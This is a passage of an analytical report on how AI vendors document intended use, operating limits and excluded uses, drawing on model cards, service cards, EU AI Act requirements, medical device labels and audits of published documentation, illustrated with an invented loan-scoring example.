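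The figures for refusals raise a similar doubt. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so with an overall accuracy of 60%, more than half of all refusals must have been correct, even when people had no help. The average could still be 45% if people who refused nobody were counted as zero, which would happen more often with 8 cases than with 32. Warning supervisors about a specific weakness is still a good idea, and repeating the experiment with equal numbers of cases would give a much clearer answer.

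### Short sessions and low stakes

Most experiments last less than an afternoon. In the studies that Berger and colleagues recoded, participants typically completed one session of about 30 cases, without practice. An officer who reviews scores every day might learn which explanations to distrust, or might stop reading them after the first week. Only one of the 45 medical studies in Jackson and colleagues' review followed people's decisions over time. In that study, doctors followed clinical guidelines more and more closely over two weeks, but it did not show what happens after a year.

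Experiments also contain far more mistakes than most systems make in use. ChestAId was wrong in a quarter of cases. In the loan experiment, the model was right 83% of the time on test data, but the researchers chose cases so that participants saw wrong advice half the time. Frequent mistakes make overreliance easier to measure, but they also give people more reason to stay alert than a system that is wrong once a week would. Real supervisors could therefore miss a larger share of errors.

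There are other reasons the results may not carry over to busy workplaces. Only two of the 45 medical studies took place in real clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues describe a separate trial in which 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with heatmaps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. A common concern in laboratory studies is that people follow the AI too readily, but these doctors seem to have made little use of it.

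The experiments hardly address the questions that newer systems raise. Only three of the 45 medical studies used language models, while most of the others gave doctors a probability or a yes-or-no answer. A supervisor who can ask a system why it ignored a blood test may find more errors, or may be talked out of a justified doubt.

Participants also have little to lose. In the loan experiment, they earned 12 pence for each correct answer, and the doctors who read the chest X-rays received a 10-dollar gift card whatever they decided. The human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act happens under very different conditions. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans may check the score more carefully than a participant would. She may also follow it more often if her bank asks for a written reason only when she overrides it.

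## How vendors should document intended use, operating limits and uses to avoid

A loan officer will know to set aside a model's score for a self-employed applicant only if the vendor has documented that it did not test the model on such applicants and the bank has told her. Vendors can follow several templates and laws when they document such limits, but few require enough detail to help an officer with a particular application.

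### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a card of one or two pages. The card covers the model's details, intended use, relevant factors, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats.

The section on intended use has fields for the main uses, the main users and *out-of-scope uses*. In the last field, the developer warns about technology that people might confuse the model with and related settings where they might try it, and recommends a more suitable model if possible. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), which users can check against their own text.

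The factors section is at least as useful for documenting limits. The developer lists everything that could foreseeably change the model's performance, then lists what the tests covered, and explains any difference. On a card for the loan model, employment status would be in the first list but not the second, so a reader could see at once that the tests didn't cover it.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample model cards. The card for a smile detector excludes emotion detection and explains that the people who labelled the training photos judged how faces looked, not what anyone felt. The card for a model that rates comment toxicity excludes fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals, but gives no reasons. A moderator who doesn't know why full automation is excluded can't tell whether a light human check would be enough.

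The second card also compares two versions of the toxicity model. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. An exclusion that is right for one version can be out of date for the next, so each release needs its own card. Mitchell and colleagues add that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubt that standard formats will soon prevent misleading cards, and recommend outside audits as well.

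Newer templates cover more. The one in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) puts potential misuse in the same field as tasks the model wasn't designed for, which can blur the difference between tasks the model does badly and uses everyone should avoid.

### Service cards, transparency notes and usage policies

Cloud companies publish similar documents for the AI services they rent out. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2022), launched its service cards with three services, including an identity document reader and a face matcher. AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* card limits the document reader to US passports and driving licences from US states. The reader "has not been trained for use on documents issued by territorial governments", such as Puerto Rico's, so a clerk holding a Puerto Rican licence can tell immediately that the limit applies.

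AWS's *Rekognition face matching* card excludes photos "too blurry and grainy for the face to be recognized by a human". It also mentions a moratorium on police use in criminal investigations. An outside laboratory tested the service on six groups divided by skin tone and gender. At a strict threshold, the service recognised at least 99.97% of true matches and rejected at least 99.99988% of false ones in every group.

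Even with accuracy this high, a customer who compares one face with those of a million strangers would get about one false match at the worst group's rate. The laboratory also used sharp, well-lit photos. AWS warns that a doorway camera takes darker and blurrier pictures than a phone, so error rates are likely to differ. It advises customers to test the service on their own images, and to consider testing again if the images or the service change.

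Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* covers tools for testing AI applications and rules out using them "for any purpose other than to evaluate content risks and jailbreak vulnerabilities". (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) This exclusion is so broad that a customer can't tell from it which other uses would be dangerous and which are merely untested. The names of these documents vary even within Microsoft, which has a transparency note for individuals who use its Copilot assistant and an "application card" for organisations (Microsoft, 2026).

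AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish *system cards* with their major models. These are usually far longer than model cards and mostly cover dangerous abilities, misuse and undesirable behaviour. Many limits on use are in a separate *usage policy*, which customers must accept. For example, OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, housing and employment without human review. A bank can learn from this policy that an officer must be involved in loan decisions, but not how often the model misjudges a loan file.

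### Instructions for use under the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, it applies from December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring. The text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", including:

- the system's intended purpose
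- the accuracy that deployers can expect, how the vendor measured it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse"
- when appropriate, performance for the people or groups on whom the vendor intends the system to be used
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data
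- what deployers need in order to interpret the output, and the measures for human oversight
- the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs

Misuse here need not be malicious. It means any use outside the intended purpose that the vendor can expect from ordinary human behaviour.

The list has no separate item for uses to avoid. If the loan vendor declares the score is for employees only, it can argue that it owes the bank no error rates for self-employed people. But the vendor can foresee that banks will score self-employed people anyway, because the formula has no input for employment status. On a sensible reading, the vendor therefore has to warn the bank. It could still dispute whether an ordinary loan refusal is a risk to fundamental rights.

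Explanation methods can supply only part of this information. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links these methods to the items on explaining and interpreting the output. Accuracy figures have to come from tests.

Article 14 deals with the supervisor. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the vendor must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

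- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

The loan officer would need the limits in writing, some training, and the authority to approve an applicant who scored 24. A tutorial like the one that improved radiologists' understanding of the lung system would help with the first two. But awareness of overreliance is a low standard, since a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. The article sets no minimum for how many wrong outputs a supervisor must catch. A vendor could go further by planting wrong scores in the files used to train officers and reporting how many they noticed.

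Supervision is also no substitute for testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements. The vendor could reduce the risk to self-employed applicants by testing the model on them, so it shouldn't just leave the problem to the loan officer.

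### Medical labels and automated vehicles

Makers of medical devices have documented limits for decades. A device's instructions list its *indications* (the conditions and patients it is for) and its *contraindications* (situations where nobody should use it because the risk clearly outweighs the benefit). EU law also requires manufacturers to name the intended users.

An operating limit can restrict a device's role in a decision as well as which patients it is used for. Innolitics, a consultancy, reproduces the US record of a machine-learning device that warns doctors when a patient's tissues may soon receive too little blood. The warning comes on average 10 to 15 minutes before oxygen in the blood returning to the heart falls to a set level. Doctors may use the device for surgical and non-surgical patients, but must not base treatment decisions on its predictions alone.

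Medical labels also distinguish missing evidence from evidence of harm. Many US drug labels carry the sentence "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." A doctor may still prescribe the drug to a child, knowing that she is relying on her own judgment. US doctors can generally use approved products outside their indications, although manufacturers face restrictions on promoting such uses. This freedom would be harder to justify for a bank that wants to try a score on self-employed applicants without evidence that it works for them. A doctor has to act in the patient's interest, whereas the bank acts for its own benefit and the applicants bear much of the risk.

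Car makers define an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work. It can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. UN Regulation 157, for example, at first allowed automated lane-keeping only up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The system must detect when it is about to leave these conditions and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it brings the car to a stop.

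The loan vendor could copy this combination of a measurable boundary, an automatic check and a safe fallback. The formula can't detect that someone is self-employed, but the bank can ask on the application form and send self-employed applicants to an officer before the system calculates a score.

### US health software and international standards

The US government is abolishing one of the most detailed mandatory templates, which applies to health-records software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). *Decision support interventions* (2025), from ONC, the federal office for health IT, lists these facts, which include the intended patients and users, and whether the tool is supposed to inform,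 augment or replace a clinician's decision. The template also has a field that Article 13 lacks, "cautioned out-of-scope use", where developers describe the tasks, situations and populations for which users should be wary of applying the tool.

ONC removed the requirement in its October 2026 final rule, HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. The rule also drops 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). Developers will no longer have to keep the 31 facts up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools for certification, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The old duties formally apply until 28 December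 2026, the main effective date given in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor such tools. This is a good reply, because a purchasing committee, unlike a doctor on a night shift, has time to assess a model's test data. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers far more than the cards.

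The FDA also doesn't review all such software. Federal law exempts some decision-support tools if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for the recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how the agency decides which tools are exempt. A tool can therefore go unreviewed partly because it gives clinicians an explanation, even though the explanation doesn't show that the tool was tested.

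International standards don't yet replace such a template. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, covers documentation and information for users but leaves the form largely to the organisation. ISO/IEC 12792, from 2025, defines common terms for what to disclose. NIST's July 2026 documentation templates are still a draft, and the European standards for high-risk systems are mostly unfinished.

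### Not tested, poor, or forbidden

The phrase "not for use with" can mean four different things, and a deployer should respond to each in a different way.

| Meaning | What supports it | Example | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | No evidence either way | The smile detector on different skin types | Test it, or keep such cases away from the system |
| Tested and found poor | Measured errors | The first toxicity model on comments containing "gay" | Wait for a version that passes the test |
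| Forbidden by policy | The vendor's decision | Police use of Amazon's face matching in criminal investigations | Ask the vendor, or use another product |
| Forbidden by law | A statute | Inferring employees' emotions at work in the EU, except for medical or safety reasons | Drop the plan, however accurate the system is |

EU law forbids a shop owner from using the smile detector to check whether the staff are cheerful, and a better model would not change that. The owner might not realize this from the card, which says the detector is unsuitable for detecting emotions. A ban also isn't evidence of poor accuracy. For example, Amazon's moratorium on police use doesn't show that its service fails on photos from criminal investigations.

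The loan vendor should take care with the phrase "not tested". If the bank takes it to mean "tested with poor results", the bank may stop lending to self-employed people. The limit is a reason to assess these applicants without the score, but it isn't evidence that they are bad risks. Amazon's phrase "has not been trained for use on" is also ambiguous, because a vendor can test a model on documents that were not in its training data.

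### A limits statement for the loan model

The vendor could give the bank the following statement, with invented test results.

> This statement covers version 2 of the score with a pass mark of 40. The score supports decisions on unsecured personal loans of up to 30,000, repaid within five years. We tested it on 10,000 such loans that three lenders made to employees in 2022 and 2023, before the lenders used the score. We counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell three months behind within two years. The borrowers' incomes ranged from 18,000 to 90,000, their debt ratios from 5 to 50, and their missed payments from 0 to 3. We don't know how well the score works for people whom those lenders refused. The table gives the errors by group, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

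| Group | Loans | Share of those who repaid that scored under 40 | Share of those who defaulted that scored 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees | 8,400 | 10% (±1) | 30% (±3) |
| Fixed-term employees | 1,400 | 15% (±2) | 35% (±6) |
| Seasonal workers | 200 | 40% (±8) | 50% (±13) |
| All | 10,000 | 11% (±1) | 32% (±3) |

> Of the permanent employees who scored under 40, 61% repaid. A low score means that an applicant is more likely than average to default, not that they will probably default. Do not use the score for the purposes below.

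| Excluded use | Kind of limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed applicants | Not tested | The test included none, and one year's profit may be a poor guide to the next |
| Mortgages, and loans above 30,000 | Not tested | The test included none |
| Seasonal workers | Tested and found poor | The score hardly separates those who repay from those who default |
| Choosing tenants or employees | Forbidden by our contract | We do not supply the score for decisions about homes or jobs |
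| Combining the score with health data to assess consumer credit | Forbidden by law | The EU's Consumer Credit Directive does not allow lenders to use such data |

> An application is outside the limits if the applicant is self-employed or does seasonal work, if a figure is missing or outside the tested range, or if the income comes from a tax return instead of payslips. The score does not show the type of work, so the lender should ask about it on the application form before calculating a score. If a case is outside the limits, the loan officer should decide from the full file without looking at the score. For a self-employed applicant, she should ask for two years of accounts. She should record which limit applied, and must not refuse the loan because the score does not cover the case. The lender should ask us for a new test before changing the pass mark, offering a new type of loan or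 installing a new version. It should also ask for one if the average income of a quarter's applicants moves more than 5,000 away from the average in our test, if officers overturn more than 10% of scores in a month, or if more than 5% of approved borrowers default within two years (in our test, 3.6% of those in permanent or fixed-term jobs did). Otherwise, we repeat the test every year. If any of these triggers applies, an officer should review every refusal until we send the results.

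A statement that gave only the totals would not show the errors for seasonal workers. Removing their 200 loans from the test would change the overall error rates by about one percentage point or less. Among seasonal workers, however, the score passes 60% of those who repay and 50% of those who default, so a pass is very weak evidence that the borrower will repay.

The 61% and the 10% in the table are consistent because they are shares of different groups. Of the 8,400 permanent employees, 7,700 repaid, and 770 of those, or 10%, scored under 40. Of the 700 who defaulted, 490 scored under 40. The group under 40 therefore contained 1,260 people, of whom 770, or 61%, repaid. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment can still reasonably refuse them as a group, but an officer who saw only the 10% might wrongly assume that nine out of ten refusals prevent a default.

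Some triggers take longer to detect than others. The bank needs two years to find out how many borrowers default, but can notice a change in applicants' incomes within a quarter. The change of pass mark is the easiest to deal with, because the vendor can recalculate the error rates from the old test data.

Compare the statement with this disclaimer:

> The score is for decision support only and does not replace professional judgment. Results may vary. Customers are responsible for ensuring that the product is suitable for their needs.

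Every sentence would also be true of a weather forecast, so an officer with a self-employed applicant's file can't tell from this wording whether to use the score. Real model cards contain similar wording. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) gives the example "not intended for production", which at least rules out a use, but without describing what would go wrong. A vendor could test its wording by giving officers 20 files, some outside the limits, and counting how many they sort correctly.

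### Who knows the limits of a general-purpose model

The loan vendor can describe its test population because the score is used for one task. A general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write software or assess a loan file, so its maker can't test every use in advance.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to give the companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The minimum, set out in Annex XII, includes the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can be built into, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training and testing data. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Annex XII doesn't require error rates for particular tasks or groups, so a maker could meet this minimum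 without mentioning a specific use such as lending.

Suppose a start-up builds an assistant for loan officers on an AI laboratory's model and sells it to a bank. The laboratory knows how the model performed in general tests and when a new version will replace it, the start-up knows which instructions and documents it adds to each request, and the bank knows who applies. None of them can tell from this knowledge alone whether the assistant treats self-employed applicants correctly, so someone has to test the whole system on those applicants' files. The start-up is best placed to do this, using files from several banks, because it sells the assistant for use by loan officers.

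The test can also go out of date without anyone at the bank noticing. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn, because suppliers update or replace the models they host. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, instructions or thresholds that shaped a result. The laboratory should therefore announce changes, and the start-up should record the version used for each file and repeat its tests after an update. An update can also fix a weakness, so an exclusion based on last year's model may rule out a use that the current one handles well.

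If the bank has its staff assess applicants with a general chatbot instead of buying from the start-up, it may legally become the vendor. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The bank would then have to do the testing and write the instructions itself.

Vendors can ask customers how they use their models. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* forbade customers to go beyond the uses they had declared, and Microsoft's *Data and Privacy* page described how existing customers could add a use by attesting to it. A vendor with a list of declared uses could test the most common ones and publish the results. An attestation shows only that the customer declared the use, not that the model performs well at it.

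### Exclusions and liability

Every exclusion also protects the vendor. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use. If the bank scores a self-employed applicant despite the exclusion, it may be in breach, and the vendor can say it gave a warning. Critics object that a vendor can use a long list of exclusions to pass any risk it doesn't want to handle on to deployers. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar complaint about developers and less powerful deployers.

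Some proposals give the critics reason to worry. *Building Trust* (2024) suggests adding a "scope" field to model cards for known problems that the producer has no intention or ability to fix. One of its sample entries reads: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." (A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in the material a language model reads.) The entry discloses the weakness honestly, so a buyer can choose another product, but it also discourages people from reporting a serious weakness. A producer could also use the field for problems it could fix.

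Vendors reply that they don't control how customers use their products. Microsoft's *Transparency note* for its OpenAI models stresses that the customer's choices affect how a system performs. Amazon can't know how well lit a customer's doorway is, and a software company can't know every rule that applies to its customers. TechRadar's *Microsoft365 Copilot transparency note urges businesses to remain compliant* reports that Microsoft told organisations to consider their own legal obligations, particularly in regulated industries.

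This reply is convincing for local conditions, such as a doorway camera or a bank's pass mark, but much weaker for groups found among applicants everywhere. If 100 banks each tested the loan score on 50 self-employed borrowers who had repaid, and the true error rate was 10%, each bank's result would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A vendor that pooled all 5,000 borrowers could run one test instead of 100, with a margin of less than 1 point.

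The AI Act also limits the effect of a vendor's exclusions. It defines a system's intended purpose partly by the vendor's promotional materials and sales statements, so a vendor that advertises a score "for every customer" can't easily exclude the self-employed in the manual. The vendor also has to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse, so excluding a use doesn't end its responsibility if it can expect customers to use the system that way anyway.

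The bank should read the exclusions before it buys. If 15% of its applicants are self-employed and another 5% do seasonal work, an officer will have to assess 200 of every 1,000 applications without a score. At half an hour each, that takes 100 hours, which could change the bank's view of the price. The bank can also use the contract to settle who pays for new tests and how much notice it gets of a new version. Nonalgorithmic advises US hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital can probably insist on this, but a small one may have to accept whatever the vendor offers, which is a good reason for the law to require at least the basic fields.

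## Audits of published documentation

Few published documents describe a model's limits as precisely as the statement for the loan score. Researchers have audited many thousands of published documents, mostly by checking which topics each one covers. They have most often studied model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

### The 2022 baseline

Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 for *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024). Only 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched the headings and text of each card for keywords and sorted the sections by topic.

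Training was covered most often, with a section in 74.3% of cards. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Sections on intended use were less common than those on training but more common than those on limitations. The preprint *What's documented in AI?* found that only 8.1% of intended-use sections mentioned misuse or out-of-scope uses, which works out to no more than about 6% of all cards.

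The 100 most downloaded models did better, and 39% of their cards had a limitations section. However, 89% of those sections included a disclaimer, such as that the model was for demonstration only.

Between 2020 and 2022, the share of model cards with a limitations section also fell, by about 0.3 percentage points a week after adjustment for the type of model, while the share with a training section rose by 0.2. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, and organisations documented limitations more thoroughly than individuals did, so an influx of hobbyists may explain part of the fall.

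### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) covers the 500 most downloaded models for classifying text as positive, neutral or negative. Four people compared each model's card by hand with the 39 fields of Hugging Face's template. They found nothing about out-of-scope use in 99% of the cards and nothing about bias, risks or limitations in 96%. For 23% of the models, a user couldn't tell which output meant "positive".

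Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) got a very different result in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards for many types of model, counting superficial mentions as well as detailed ones. Kadasi's sample also included hundreds of models that hardly anyone used, since the top 100 accounted for over 99.99% of all downloads of such models. The share of cards found to include out-of-scope uses therefore depends heavily on which cards researchers choose and how strictly they read them.

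Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in model cards, including 97 for usage information. A reader comparing models therefore can't rely on finding that information under the same heading in each card.

In the largest recent count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool that turns a model's page into a machine-readable inventory. They ran it on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found documented limitations for 17% of the models and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. It found no intended uses for any model, which is hard to believe given the other audits, so it probably failed to recognise them.

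| Audit | Sample | Method | Share with information on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards from 2022 | Keyword search | Limitations: 17% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 models for one task | Four readers per card | Limitations: 4%; out-of-scope use: 1% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of many types | Three levels of detail | Out-of-scope use: about 60% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Extraction software | Limitations: 17% |

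None of the large counts suggests that developers now routinely describe limits. The two 17% figures come from different samples and methods, so they don't prove that nothing changed in four years.

### Information outside the card

A developer may also publish information outside the model card. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) followed the links from the cards of 26 models that write software and collected 77 documents. A language model then scored how much evidence these contained on 20 ethical aspects of how developers build models, such as consent, pay and energy use. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the cards alone and 2.82 with the linked documents.

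Including the linked documents also changed the apparent trend in disclosure from one release to the next. The cards alone showed 14 large declines and 7 large improvements, but with the linked documents included, there were 7 declines and 16 improvements. Auditors who read only the cards can therefore report a decline when developers have merely moved the information.

The 20 aspects don't include operating limits, so the difference might be larger or smaller for those. A loan officer is also unlikely to find a limit in the appendix of a linked paper. Even if she does, the paper may describe another version of the model. Xu and colleagues found several forms of this mismatch.

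### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of the companies behind the best-known general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These companies are far larger than most developers on Hugging Face. Seven reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored the items independently and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then dispute the scores.

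The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and part of the fall in 2025 comes from changes in method. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. Half as many companies also submitted reports as in 2024, and companies that submit reports tend to score higher. But some of the fall reflects less disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

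The companies disclosed much more about which uses they forbid than about where their models perform badly. All 13 published which uses they permit, restrict and prohibit, and on average they met 69% of the indicators on usage policies. They met an average of 32% of the indicators on risks, a category that now includes limitations. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time.

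None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with the training data, so a model may have been trained on some of the answers. Six published no procedure for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it hard to tell whether a documented limit still applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories' system cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods.

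### Public summaries of medical devices

The US regulator, the FDA, publishes summaries of its decisions on AI medical devices, but many don't describe the patients in the tests, even though regulators review the evidence before sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 95.5% of devices lacked demographic information about the study population and 91.3% lacked any assessment of bias. In a separate review of 692 devices, cited in *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, 46.1% had detailed performance results and 3.6% had data on race or ethnicity.

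To apply a medical device's limits, a doctor needs to know which patients it was tested on. If a summary gives the overall accuracy but not the patients' ages, she can't tell whether the result covers a child. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that summaries report age ranges inconsistently, so even researchers may misidentify which devices are for children.

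Documentation in Japan has similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of approved products and found that they lacked results by demographic group and details of the test conditions. Hospitals may find more in manufacturers' white papers or academic articles, which the review didn't cover.

Longer summaries may not solve the problem. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that FDA summaries can contain plenty of technical and procedural detail but still give outsiders little to assess. They present this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

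*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of reports of harm after sale for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Many entries were missing, vague or inaccurate, and the database had no information on whether the training and test data represented the patients. These reports therefore don't make up for what is missing from the published documentation.

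Auditors could ask a similar question of public-sector algorithm registers: how many records name the cases in which staff should not use the tool?

### True, specific or merely present

Suppose the limitations section of the loan vendor's model card contains only "Results may vary." A keyword search would count the section as present. A human reader would mark it as vague, but would give full marks to a table showing a 40% error rate for seasonal workers, even if the vendor had made up that figure. Checking the figure requires the test data or the model itself.

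Kadasi and colleagues ran the models. About 88% of those they could compare scored lower on standard data sets than on their own cards, and they concluded that the developers had overstated performance. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because most cards didn't name their test data and the researchers had to use other texts on similar subjects. On new Reddit comments, the average score was 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.74 on the cards. A developer could have honestly measured a score of 0.74 on product reviews. The experiment is good evidence that a card's score may not hold for other kinds of text, and users should be able to find that warning in a section on limits.

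A lack of published documentation doesn't prove that no tests were done. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* relies on public registries and acknowledges that manufacturers may have run studies they never published. It also doesn't compare AI devices with devices that don't use AI, which may have the same gaps.

### Why vendors leave out limits

Wan and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to commercial incentives. Good results on a model's abilities help sell it, while publishing its risks could make lawsuits more likely. Usage policies and terms of use, by contrast, protect the company.

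Of the companies that declined to take part in the index, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The third reason is unconvincing, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, whose customers have good reason to ask for such information.

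Mamirov and colleagues add that documentation takes staff time and can reveal trade secrets. The knowledge it requires is often spread across engineering, safety and communications teams, and developers have to choose among several competing templates. Few outsiders can check the documentation, so vendors face few consequences for doing it poorly.

The reason may also lie with the template. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) concludes that documentation on Hugging Face either doesn't meet users' needs or lacks adequate enforcement. Making the template's fields compulsory could help if users need them, but will mostly produce filler if they don't.

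A Hugging Face user study, cited in *What's documented in AI?*, found that developers had the most difficulty writing the sections on uses and limitations. Interviews summarised in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* found that developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

Model cards can be quick to write. For the download experiment in *What's documented in AI?*, a Hugging Face employee wrote 42 detailed cards in about 40 minutes each. But the employee could only describe what was already known about each model, and finding out something new, such as how well a loan score works for seasonal workers, takes far longer.

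### Prompts and automatic fields

Software can estimate the carbon emissions from training and fill in that field automatically, but it can't determine which uses the developer would consider unsafe. In the 2022 data, 542 of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact had text that matched the templates of model-building tools, which record these emissions.

For such fields, a tool can at least remind the developer to write something. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes DocML, which prompts data scientists to complete a model card as they work. The researchers compared people who used DocML with people who knew about model cards but didn't have the tool. They acknowledge that a laboratory study can't properly test the effect of prompts, because they had just reminded both groups that model cards exist. They would have preferred to watch developers at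 work over a longer period, but too few used model cards.

### Readers and their choices

Some people choose models without reading much about them. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports on interviews with eight computer science researchers, who relied mainly on what their colleagues used. Five chose by cost and four by trial and error. One consulted a vendor's documentation before choosing a model to analyse video, while another picked ChatGPT because it was the first to become popular in the lab. Once they had a model that worked, they tended to keep it for later projects. These eight researchers can't represent hospital or bank purchasing departments, which may read more because they have more to lose.

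More popular models tend to have more complete model cards. Among the 500 models that Kadasi and colleagues examined, the rank correlation between completeness and downloads was 0.62. More complete cards may attract users, but developers may also put more work into the cards of models that are already popular.

To try to tell these explanations apart, the researchers added new cards to 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and were added in two batches, a week apart. The researchers then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

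In the first batch, of 26 models, average weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while those of the comparison models didn't change significantly. Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain the difference between the batches, though the preprint suggests that it may have hidden an effect in the first. The evidence that cards increase downloads is therefore weak.

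Downloads are also a poor measure of whether people respect a model's limits. A card with clear exclusions should deter people whose purpose the model doesn't suit, so a good card could reduce downloads. Opinions about a card are no better. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) tested a new format on 23 practitioners, who gave feedback on matters including cost and ease of maintenance. The paper calls the results preliminary.

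A bank could use its own records to measure whether a documented exclusion changes how its officers use a model. If the vendor of a loan model added an exclusion for self-employed applicants in June, the bank could compare how many such applicants its officers scored in May and in July. It could also ask the officers who still used the score whether they had seen the exclusion, because the remedy depends on whether they missed the warning or ignored it.

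## Cases of use outside the stated limits

When an organisation uses an AI system in a way its vendor excluded, a lawsuit or investigation can show who had seen the warning and why it didn't prevent that use. Such records exist for policing, sentencing, driving and legal work. In a contrasting case, a hospital used a sepsis model for its intended purpose and found that it performed far below the vendor's figures.

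### Face recognition: a lead that became an arrest

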